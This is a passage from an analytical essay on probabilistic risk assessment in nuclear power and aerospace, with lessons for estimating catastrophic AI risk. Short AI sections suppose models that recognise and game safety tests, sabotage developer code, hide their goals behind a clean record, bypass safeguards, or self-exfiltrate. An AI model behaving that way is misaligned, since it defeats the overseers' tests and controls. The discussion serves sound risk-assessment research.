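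The table follows one sequence through all three levels, using invented round numbers. The sequence begins when a plant loses power from the grid. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps still need electricity, which here comes from two diesel generators. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core for some hours.

| Level | Event | Probability | Frequency of the sequence so far |
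|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant loses grid power | 3% a year | Once in 33 years |
| 1 | Both generators fail | 0.2% | Once in 17,000 years |
| 1 | The steam-driven pump fails | 10% | Once in 170,000 years |
| 1 | Nobody restores power before the core overheats | 50% | Once in 330,000 years |
| 2 | The containment building fails | 10% | Once in 3.3 million years |
| 3 | Wind carries the release over a town before people leave | 20% | Once in 17 million years |

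If each generator fails 3% of the time, independent failures would disable both 0.09% of the time. The table's 0.2% is higher because it includes failures with a shared cause, whose probability analysts estimate with a beta factor or a similar model.

A real assessment contains many sequences. Analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency, the result they quote most often. They usually state it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

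### Where the inputs come from

Analysts count the failures in a plant's regular equipment tests and combine them with results from the whole industry. Suppose industry records give a 3% failure rate for generators, and the analysts give those records the same weight as 100 tests at this plant. If the plant's generators then fail 4 times in 50 tests, Bayes' theorem gives a new estimate of (3 + 4) / (100 + 50), or 4.7%.

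Operators' mistakes are harder to count. In SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, an ordinary diagnosis starts with a 1 in 100 chance of error and an ordinary action with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Analysts then use their judgment to choose multipliers for conditions such as stress, time pressure and poor instructions. High stress doubles the chance of error and a highly complex task multiplies it by five, so a diagnosis with both has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong.

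For earthquakes, geologists estimate how often shaking of a given strength will occur at the site, and engineers estimate how likely that shaking is to disable the plant. Suppose moderate shaking happens once in 1,000 years and has a 1% chance of causing core damage. Strong shaking happens once in 10,000 years and has a 20% chance, and extreme shaking happens once in 100,000 years and has a 90% chance. Multiplying each frequency by its chance of core damage and adding the results gives about a 4 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, about half of it from strong shaking. Analysts can treat floods the same way, using the height of the water instead of the strength of the shaking.

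No site has measurements going back 100,000 years, so the figures for the rarest events are extrapolations. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency's models of hazards such as earthquakes are probably less mature than its models of failures inside the plant. Most of the agency's models also leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant.

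### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis committee

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sponsored the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, to estimate the risk that commercial reactors posed to the public. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed the three-year, $3 million project, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history. Some officials hoped the study would prove that reactors were safe, but others were nervous about it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of the nervous officials, Stephen Hanauer, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

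The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, appointed a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the risk estimate in the study they reviewed was too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty ranges were too narrow. Many inputs had little data behind them, the study treated common-cause failures inadequately, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. The study also gave no credit for people improvising during an accident, which would have lowered the estimate. But the committee doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added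 almost nothing to the risk.

The committee also found the report "inscrutable". Reviewers had great difficulty following any calculation from beginning to end, and the committee thought peer review was the best way to make such a complex study credible. The executive summary, which most policymakers read instead, did not emphasize the uncertainty enough.

Yet the committee considered fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. The study had already improved safety by showing which failures mattered most. For example, it had traced the largest part of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The committee was much more cautious about absolute probabilities and thought analysts should generally not calculate them without adequate data. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the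 method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

Lewis agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. In January 1979, the NRC said in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International that it did not consider the study's figure for overall risk reliable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), argues that the study probably overestimated the risk, and that if it underestimated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four.

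### Three Mile Island and the second generation of studies

The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months after their report, in March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, and a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident supported the study's findings about which failures were dangerous, but a single accident could not confirm its estimate of how often they would happen.

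The Lewis committee had also recommended studying events that could have developed into serious accidents. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from US plants between 1969 and 1979 and identified 169 such precursors. For each, they estimated the chance that it would have led to severe core damage. They put the plants' risk over that period at 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts, although the comparison is inexact because severe core damage can stop short of a melt.

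About half of the new estimate came from Three Mile Island alone. The director of the center that did the work warned that the result could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. Many of the failure rates for individual systems agreed with the Reactor Safety Study's within a factor of ten. Even an error of that size can matter, because if two safety systems each fail ten times as often as analysts think, both will fail together a hundred times as often.

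In 1990, the NRC published NUREG-1150, a successor to the Reactor Safety Study. NUREG-1150 assessed five plants separately and used expert panels for questions that the data could not settle. For accidents that started inside the plant, the average core damage frequency ranged from about 4 in a million per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 3 in 10,000 per year at Zion in Illinois.

The range for a single plant was also wide. At Surry in Virginia, the 90% interval ran from about 7 in a million to 130 in a million, so the top was nearly 20 times the bottom. The 2026 bowtie assessment of losing control of AI was based on far less data, but the top of its 90% interval is only 1.3 times the bottom.

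### Standards, peer review and current rules

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a joint standard for nuclear risk assessments. It states what analysts must do at each stage, such as identifying events that could start an accident or estimating human error. Engineers who did not work on the assessment compare it with the standard and record any shortcomings. The standard also requires analysts to update the model as the plant changes and new data arrive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its Regulatory Guide 1.200 how it decides whether an assessment is good enough to support a regulatory decision.

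These assessments have mostly supplemented fixed engineering requirements. Their role is growing for new designs under Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 makes the assessment central to classifying equipment by its importance to safety and to planning for emergencies and security. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet.

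Part 53 is one piece of a wider revision that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The trade magazine POWER reported a 553-page licensing proposal in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A further proposal in September, covering both existing and new plants, would match earthquake requirements more closely to risk (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

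In November, the NRC announced that its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the change focuses the committee's expertise where it matters most. Peer review under the ASME/ANS standard is separate from the committee's work and remains in place. But the NRC is narrowing one form of outside scrutiny while giving risk assessment a larger role for advanced reactors, many of which have little or no operating history.

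### Measuring near misses

After Three Mile Island, the NRC made the study of precursors permanent. Plants must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns, and analysts select the more serious ones for the Accident Sequence Precursor program. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the two calculations they use. If an event such as a loss of power has started an accident sequence, analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail too. If broken equipment is found before it is needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

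An event generally counts as a precursor if its estimated chance of leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least 1 in 1,000. For example, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost outside power in July 2024. The reactor shut down automatically and its emergency generators and pumps started. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives this event a 4 in a million chance of leading to core damage.

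The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, where staff found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage and other faults had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The Rancho Seco plant in California came much closer to core damage in 1978. The power supply to some instruments failed, and operators delayed sending in emergency water because a faulty reading indicated there was already enough. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 30%.

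Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, which a simple count of incidents would not show. The long-term record is encouraging, but 16 of the precursors in the last three years involved failures of emergency diesel generators, matching the program's highest count for a three-year period.

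Precursor scores are only a partly independent check on risk assessments, because analysts calculate them with the same kind of plant model. If a model underestimates how often the remaining safeguards fail together, the score will be too low. According to an early NRC document, the precursor program's most reliable use was finding important accident sequences, and reviewers had raised substantive questions about the absolute frequencies.

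### Predictions and actual accidents

Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving aside smaller partial meltdowns at early reactors, three accidents have severely damaged a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after a tsunami disabled their backup power, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years.

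The next table shows how surprising three accidents would be if every reactor had the same core damage frequency and accidents were independent.

| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | 0.0001% |

The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 looks optimistic, but the record does not rule it out. A worldwide average of 1 in 100,000 or lower is very hard to believe.

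The physicist Suvrat Raju made a Bayesian version of this argument in 2016 and concluded with very high confidence that the accident record contradicts the industry's predictions. As an invented example, suppose someone is 99% sure that accidents happen on average once in 100,000 reactor-years, and gives the remaining 1% to once in 5,000. Exactly three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are about 179 times as likely under the second rate as under the first, so after learning of them, this person should be only 36% sure of the first.

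Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from larger sets of events. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares 99 events at nuclear facilities with the predictions of risk assessments, and finds that the assessments underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that almost all statistical studies of past accidents have found that nuclear risk assessments greatly underestimate the risk.

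Defenders of the assessments reply that these comparisons should not pool different reactors, because an assessment of one plant does not predict what will happen at another. The 99 events happened at several kinds of nuclear facility. Chernobyl's reactor had an unstable design and lacked the kind of containment building used at Western plants, and owners everywhere made changes after Three Mile Island.

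This reply has some merit. Suppose 90% of reactors have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year and the other 10% have a frequency of 1 in 1,000. In 20,000 reactor-years there would be about 2.2 accidents on average, 2 of them at the worse reactors. The record would look much like the real one, even though an estimate of 1 in 100,000 was correct for 90% of reactors.

Someone has to identify the more dangerous reactors before they have accidents. Raju argued that his conclusion holds under any reasonable allowance for differences between countries and periods. At Fukushima, the operator had not completed a full probabilistic assessment of tsunamis, so a low estimate for failures inside the plant would have been falsely reassuring. Treating every plant as unique also makes its estimate almost impossible to test, because a plant with a true accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year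 will almost certainly close before it has an accident, and so will most plants that are ten times as dangerous.

### What assessments of AI have and lack

Assessors of AI have partial substitutes for some of these ingredients and nothing comparable for others.

| Ingredient | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of safeguards | Repeated tests of similar equipment | Tests of current systems, which may differ greatly from later ones |
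| Human error | Basic error rates, adjusted for working conditions | Drills could supply some rates for staff who oversee AI |
| Outside pressures | Studies of earthquakes and floods | Judgments about competition, politics and misuse |
| Standard | A joint ASME/ANS standard | Proposed frameworks, such as PRA for AI, but no agreed standard |
| Peer review | Outside engineers check the model against the standard | Occasional, as with Carlsmith's invited reviewers |
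| Near misses | Mandatory reports, scored with plant models | Incident reports, but no accepted model for scoring them |
| Accidents | Three severe accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | No extinction or permanent loss of control |

A generator that starts in 97 tests out of 100 will probably start about as often in similar conditions during an emergency. The same success rate is weaker evidence about an AI system that may detect signs of a test and behave differently.

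Precursor analysis may be the easiest of these practices to copy. The invented event tree, which gives a 21.6% chance of catastrophe once an AI agent has copied itself outside its developer's control, already has the right form. Assessors could score real incidents in the same way and publish the assumptions behind each score. At first they would rely mostly on judgment, but developers could measure some of the inputs, such as how quickly staff find and shut down a runaway agent in an unannounced drill.

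## How aerospace engineers build and check their estimates

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times in 30 years and lost two crews. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk for both, but only the airliner engineers have a long enough record to check whether the overall estimate is about right.

### The Space Shuttle

During the Apollo program, a probabilistic risk assessment put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared the damage such an estimate could cause and stopped the work. Apollo crews went on to land on the Moon six times. For the Shuttle, engineers instead listed the ways each part could fail and judged how serious each failure would be. This identified thousands of critical parts but did not let them add up the risks.

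The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, however, a NASA director gives the agency's estimate before the accident as 1 in 10,000.

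NASA was slow to adopt PRA even after Challenger. *Space Shuttle* (1996), a review by the congressional watchdog GAO, reported that a contractor's 1995 study gave a median estimate of 1 in 145, but that NASA still relied mainly on its engineers' judgment. Some officials told GAO that people distrusted the method because they did not understand it. A limited assessment in 1998 gave an estimate of 1 in 234, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

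In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam insulation had punctured its wing during launch. By then NASA was building a much fuller model. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes it. Almost 200 people contributed, including engineers, astronauts and managers, and a panel of outside experts reviewed the methods. The 2006 version gave a risk of 1 in 67 per flight. The 2009 version gave 1 in 85, with a 90% interval from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59.

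The table compares these estimates with the two losses in 135 flights, assuming in each case that the risk never changed.

| Estimated risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers before Challenger) | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 234 (1998) | 0.6 | 11% |
| 1 in 145 (1995) | 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers before Challenger) | 1.4 | 39% |
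| 1 in 85 (2009) | 1.6 | 47% |
| 1 in 67 (2006) | 2.0 | 60% |

The flight record rules out the managers' figure but doesn't show which of the other estimates is best. Hamlin and colleagues observed that their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with the record, which was then two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because their estimate describes the Shuttle of 2009, after many repairs and redesigns, while most of the record comes from earlier and more dangerous versions.

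### What hindsight changed

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) gave a clearer picture of how dangerous earlier versions of the Shuttle were. It used NASA's then-current risk model, which included everything engineers had learned in 30 years, to recalculate the risk at important points in the program's history.

The estimated risk of the early shuttle flights was far higher than even the engineers had thought. Benjamin and colleagues put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a newspaper account that puts it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011.

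Most of the increase came from two hazards that analysts had known about but underrated. A catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor destroyed Challenger, and debris that hit the shuttle during launch destroyed Columbia. To see how much the accidents had taught NASA, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the high early probabilities for these two hazards with the low present-day ones, as if neither accident had happened. They concluded that a detailed PRA just before Challenger's last flight would have found about a fifth of the true risk, or about 1 in 50 if the true risk was 1 in 10.

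Hamlin also found that flying safely did not by itself make the Shuttle safer. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had fixed its main causes, and then fell in steps after each accident. But in the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam. More foam came off, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

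The retrospective figures still come from a model. A risk of 1 in 10 on each of the first 25 flights implies an average of 2.5 losses, and NASA had one. At that risk, the chance of one loss or none is 27%, so the figure is plausible. But analysts who know which accidents happened may overestimate how likely those accidents were.

GAO recounts that Challenger's motor joint had a recent history of problems and that the contractor at first recommended against launching, but the officials who decided to launch knew neither fact. Better calculations would not have helped them without that information. The Shuttle's program manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", which is too generous in the case of Challenger.

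Other rockets also carried hidden risks at first. Benjamin and colleagues compared each rocket's total risk on its early flights with the part that came from known hazards. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas, but the two were nearly equal for the Delta rocket. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its ten first-year launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

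These ratios give a rough size for the entry that Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to add for everything they had not thought of. An analyst who finds a known risk of 1 in 300 for a new rocket might multiply it by three to ten and report 1 in 100 to 1 in 30. Engineers learned these ratios from rockets that failed, so analysts have no comparable basis for choosing a multiplier for AI.

### Artemis

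NASA faces the same shortage of flights with Artemis, its program to return people to the Moon. In March 2026, its inspector general published the program's thresholds for the risk of losing a crew. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives them as 1 in 30 for each of the first two landing missions, from launch to splashdown, and 1 in 40 for the part at the Moon. The comparable figures are 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the Shuttle, the latter based on its actual record.

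The 1 in 30 figure is a limit that the mission has to meet, though some news coverage treated it as an estimate of the risk. The true risk could be higher or lower. If hidden hazards tripled the known risk, as they did for Atlas, engineers would have to get the known risk down to 1 in 90 to stay within the limit. The NASA inspector general's summary, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, also reports gaps in NASA's testing and in its analysis of how a crew might survive an emergency.

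NASA officials declined to give a figure for the risk of Artemis II, which flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, cited the small amount of data and offered only a range. New rockets have failed on about half of their first flights, while a program that launches regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 on its second or third. He placed Artemis II somewhere between the two. The range is for the mission not going as planned, which can happen without anyone dying.

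NASA had previously been more willing to publish risk estimates. According to the Colorado television station KRDO, the agency shared them in the Shuttle era and gave a figure of 1 in 125 for the Orion spacecraft before its uncrewed flight in 2022.

Honeycutt also doubted what the models meant, because they rank small meteoroids and orbiting debris as the biggest danger, yet the last two disasters began during launch. The Shuttle record is only weak evidence against this ranking, though. The 2009 model estimated a 1 in 277 chance that debris in orbit would destroy a shuttle on each flight. At that rate, there was a 61% chance that it would destroy none in 135 flights. Debris also ranked first partly because NASA had already reduced the danger from foam.

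The Artemis II crew came home safely (Howell, 2026, *What comes after the moon?*), but one success changes the estimated risk very little. Someone who thought before the flight that the risk of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 30 should now give 1 in 30 a probability of 52%.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe set a far stricter standard for airliners. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the regulators interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely that fault is.

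Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past accident rates. Airliners had had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number they acknowledged was arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

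To show that a design meets the target, engineers first list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They rate each failure by its effects. A "major" failure may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Engineers then use fault trees and component failure rates to check that the design stays within each limit, and look separately for anything that could disable several backups at once.

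Suppose an airliner has three hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion. If 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew had no procedure for losing all three because the designers had considered it so unlikely. They steered with the remaining engines and crash-landed, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

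Engineers do not give software a failure rate in these calculations, because a program with a mistake in it fails the same way every time the same conditions arise. Instead, they set stricter rules for writing and testing software whose failure would be more serious. These rules make mistakes less likely, but they do not provide a probability to use in a fault tree.

### The 737 MAX

An assessment can follow all these steps and still fail if an early assumption is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

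Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. This rating made the single sensor acceptable and meant Boeing did not have to do its most rigorous analysis.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without simulating the broken sensor. In the real flights, the broken sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. MCAS also activated again after they corrected it, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

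The crash risk depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose the sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots fail to recover 1 time in 10,000, the aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion target, but if they fail half the time, it crashes once in 200,000 hours.

The same assumption affected the decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. That estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would now respond correctly. The second crash came three months later. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event.

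### Downer's argument

John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, doubts that calculations like these could establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Tests are far too short to observe such a rate, and every model depends on judgments about which conditions matter and which failures are independent. Yet airliners are extremely reliable. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that engineers know this from many years of service and achieved it by changing designs slowly and learning from crashes.

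In 1988, for example, a large part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the pressure safely. They had not understood the way many tiny cracks could join up in an old aircraft. Downer considers such accidents unavoidable, because the engineers' belief was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. Airlines and manufacturers changed how they inspected and maintained older aircraft. The lesson was also useful for later airliners because they had similar fuselages.

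Engineers can use a long operating record to check the overall target, but not the estimate for each kind of failure. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 67 years to complete a billion hours. But 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, would cause about 1.5 crashes a year in that fleet. If system failures caused ten crashes a year, engineers would soon know that something was wrong.

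Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but it made fewer than 100,000 flights. A single crash in 2000 was therefore enough to take its safety record from one of the best of any airliner to one of the worst.

Downer thinks reactors are in a similar position. There are only a few hundred, their designs vary, and severe accidents do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Near misses and equipment tests provide good evidence about the parts, but much less about how a whole plant behaves in a rare accident.

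Even if his argument is right, the calculations still have some use. The rule against single faults and the search for shared causes shaped the design of the aircraft that earned the good safety record, so it is hard to say how much of their safety came from analysis and how much from experience. The 737 MAX fits both views. Boeing had built 737s for half a century, but that experience was little help in judging a new piece of software, and a better analysis would have caught the problem.

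### Does AI build up a record?

AI systems get far more use than airliners ever had, and some products handle millions of conversations a day. This use lets developers find common failures quickly, and even some rare ones. But Downer's argument depends on each new system being much like the last, and developers release new models every few months. A new airliner keeps many proven parts, whereas retraining can change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended.

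Suppose each version of an AI agent completes 10 million tasks before its developer replaces it, and an assessor thinks past tasks lose half their value as evidence with each new version. The current version's tasks count as 10 million, the previous version's as 5 million, the one before that as 2.5 million, and so on. The total never exceeds 20 million, however many versions the developer releases. If versions changed so little that 90% of the value carried over, the total could approach 100 million.

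A change in use also makes a safety record weaker evidence. A model that has answered questions safely for a year may then get access to a company's servers and permission to work alone for days. Few of its past conversations tested what it would do with that access. Unlike an airliner, an AI could also build up a good record while hiding its goals.

Developers could make the record more useful by extending an AI's permissions gradually and by keeping some safeguards, such as access controls and shutdown equipment, the same across versions. Those safeguards could then accumulate their own operating history, although a more capable model might still bypass them.

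## Testing an estimate of an event that has never happened

A run of successes puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

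The rule of three is of little use when applied directly to extinction. If each of the last ten years counts as one trial, the absence of an extinction rules out only an annual risk above about 26%, at 95% confidence (3/n is slightly too high for so few trials). Also, anyone alive to count the years will find no extinction among them, however high the risk was.

### What a clean record can show

Engineers who write flight-control software have faced a version of this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on average only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one test copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

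Fixing bugs as testing reveals them is too slow to reach the target failure rate. In one program studied, the chance of failure fell to about 1 in 1,300 per input after programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after they had removed 23, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find.

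Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayes' theorem. Someone with no prior view about a program who sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours, the chance that it will run for another million is about 0.1%. An engineer who believes after a 1,000-hour test that the program will probably last a million hours must have believed it before the test.

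Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to a development method that has always worked. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other evidence, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's first ten AI models have all been safe, the eleventh has about an 8% chance of being unsafe by this formula. The formula applies only if every attempt is alike, an assumption they considered optimistic even for ordinary software.

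An extinction risk of 10% is high enough that 30 trials without an extinction would rule it out, but each trial would have to be a separate civilization developing advanced AI. Repeated trials are possible only for individual parts of an assessment, such as how often a model tries to sabotage its developer's code.

The 3/n rule works only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model passes 30,000 sabotage tests, the rule puts the upper limit on its rate of sabotage at 1 in 10,000. But if the model recognized 99% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognized all of them, the tests set no limit. An assessor rarely knows how many tests a model recognized, and so rarely knows the true limit.

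### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those who lose by it, such as companies that want to release their models openly. A forecast used to support the restriction therefore needs a justification that a skeptic could accept.

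One possible justification for an estimate is a record of similar cases. Car insurers have such a record, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

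A forecaster could also rely on a theory. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

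Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's past successes cannot support a forecast of extinction. Someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting AI catastrophes, and nobody can score an extinction forecast afterward. They also argue that a track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

To support their argument about exaggeration, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Under this score, they estimate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of 100 million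 forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of being ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

The 100 million is a rough scale, 1 divided by 0.01⁴, which leaves out the constants. The full calculation starts from the exaggerator's average loss. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%, and the loss averages 0.01²/4, or 0.000025 points per question. Luck matters far more, since the variance of a single score is about 0.25. If each forecaster answers N different questions, the gap between their averages has a variance of 0.5/N. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster is ahead, the expected gap must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

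N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion.

But there is no need to give the two forecasters different questions. On the same questions, they get identical scores 99% of the time, and most of the luck cancels out. The variance of the difference falls to about 0.000025 per question, which gives

N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 110,000.

That is still far more than any forecaster's record on extinction-like events could supply. But only about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions would matter, because the rest have true probabilities above 1%.

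Cruder exaggeration is easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is evidence against the 1% under the 3/n rule. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". They also object that a person's record on bank failures or volcanic eruptions may not show whether that person exaggerates the risk from AI, and this objection still holds.

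They also suggest that scoring rules push estimates upward, because a forecaster who is unsure of a probability does best by reporting the mean of the possible values, which is often higher than the median. This is a weak objection because the mean is the figure a decision should use, as the example of the four urns of black balls showed.

### Replies

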